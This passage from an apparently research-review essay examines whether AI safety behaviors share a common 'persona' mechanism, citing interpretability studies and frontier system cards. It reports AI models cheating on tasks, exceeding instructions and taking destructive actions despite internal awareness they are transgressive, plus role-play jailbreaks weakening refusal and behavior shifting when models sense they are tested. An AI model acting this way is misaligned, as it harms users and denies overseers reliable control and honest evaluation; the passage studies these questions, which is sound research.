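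The designs in *Hidden APIs* differ in architecture. A persona would have to arise within one architecture, so a better control would have two networks with the same architecture that behave alike for different reasons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to make networks with different mechanisms for one task. The researchers learn several explicit programs for the task, read them to check that they differ, and train transformers of various sizes to carry out each program.

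An experimenter might fine-tune two copies of a chat model to have matching refusal, honesty and deference scores. One copy would be trained so that swapping a chosen part of its internal state between two runs changes all three behaviors. The other would be trained so that each behavior has its own part, and swapping that part leaves the other two behaviors unchanged. Analysts would then run the protocol without knowing which copy was which.

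None of these studies planted a shared or separate safety design in a chat model, and two others show why a test that succeeded on such a model might not work on others. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the strength of the quirk closely across methods, then applied four interpretability techniques. How easily the techniques found the quirk still depended strongly on how the model had acquired it. The quirk was often harder to find when it was mixed into the original post-training data, as might happen in real development, than after ordinary fine-tuning. It was usually much harder to find when a second model learned it from the first one's responses. A planted persona could therefore be unrealistically easy to find.

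The other difficulty is that the correct answer is unknown for real models. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) checks its method on planted interactions and on circuits that a compiler wrote into a transformer, where the correct answer is known. For refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, the only available check is whether the method predicts behavior. The paper notes that predicting behavior does not show that the method has recovered something the model represents.

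### From induced misalignment to ordinary safety

Most of the causal evidence for a common source comes from models that researchers deliberately made misaligned, and for those models it is fairly good. Nadaf compared the internal shifts in three separately fine-tuned copies of one model and found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of matched size. Training on bad financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely. But all three copies learned from bad advice in a similar format, so some of the similarity could come from a shared tone.

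A common source of misbehavior does not imply a common source of good behavior. A malicious persona might override a refusal mechanism and an honesty mechanism that have nothing else in common. Evidence about ordinary safety has to come from uncorrupted models, where the results are less favorable to the persona explanation. Removing a persona direction hardly changed refusal in Zhong and Li's models or in Reblitz-Richardson's, though both tests covered only refusal and only one way of extracting a persona. However, Lu and colleagues' cap on the Assistant Axis removed more than half of the harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks. These findings are compatible if role-play can weaken refusal by drawing a model out of character, while refusal in ordinary conversation hardly depends on the persona directions measured so far.

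Another experiment from Reblitz-Richardson presented borderline requests under four persona framings, and removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 closed the gaps between the framings. This does not show that a persona acts through refusal, because the removal made the model comply with every request, and no gap could remain after that.

Model size also limits the evidence, since many of the experiments used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. OpenAI found a toxic persona latent in GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, so the phenomenon isn't confined to small models. But that finding still concerns induced misalignment. Anthropic mapped the Assistant Axis only in open models from other developers.

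The most detailed evidence from a recent frontier model is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, describes an experiment that comes close to a persona test. When Anthropic steered the model with vectors for rigorous characters, such as a perfectionist or a cautious one, the model took destructive actions less often while using software tools. This result passes a steering test on one behavior but fails a discriminant test, because vectors for negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia had a similar effect. The summary attributes both effects to more deliberation before acting, which may make a model safer whatever its character.

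The card also contains a test of several behaviors at once. In an earlier version of the model, Anthropic suppressed representations connected with being tested or watched. Cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions increased modestly, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. The vectors were not persona vectors, so this is not a test of the shared-persona hypothesis. But it shows that an intervention in a frontier model can change some safety behaviors and leave others alone, as we would expect if they had separate mechanisms. It also shows that developers already have the tools for the fuller test.

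Anthropic's comparison of the model before and after post-training is harder to reconcile with the persona account. Both versions continued transcripts that led up to a bad action. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions became more common after post-training, while deception and destructive actions became somewhat less common. A single persona that simply became better or worse would not produce this pattern, although one that became more eager and more honest might. Anthropic traced some of the changes to training examples that rewarded closely related behavior, and concluded that those examples explain at least some effects better than general internal mechanisms do. The transcripts came from the post-trained model, which makes the earlier version's behavior on them hard to interpret.

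Evidence from a frontier model also suggests that recognizing harm is not enough to produce safe conduct. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internal representations indicate awareness that the actions are transgressive. Perhaps a drive to finish the task outweighs the harm signal, or the signal doesn't affect the decision.

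None of these analyses ablates a persona direction in an unmodified frontier model and then scores refusal, honesty and acceptance of correction together. Developers rely mainly on behavioral tests to check whether safe behavior generalizes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies which alignment evaluations the company built after training, a precaution against the model having learned the test. OpenAI also warns in the card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.
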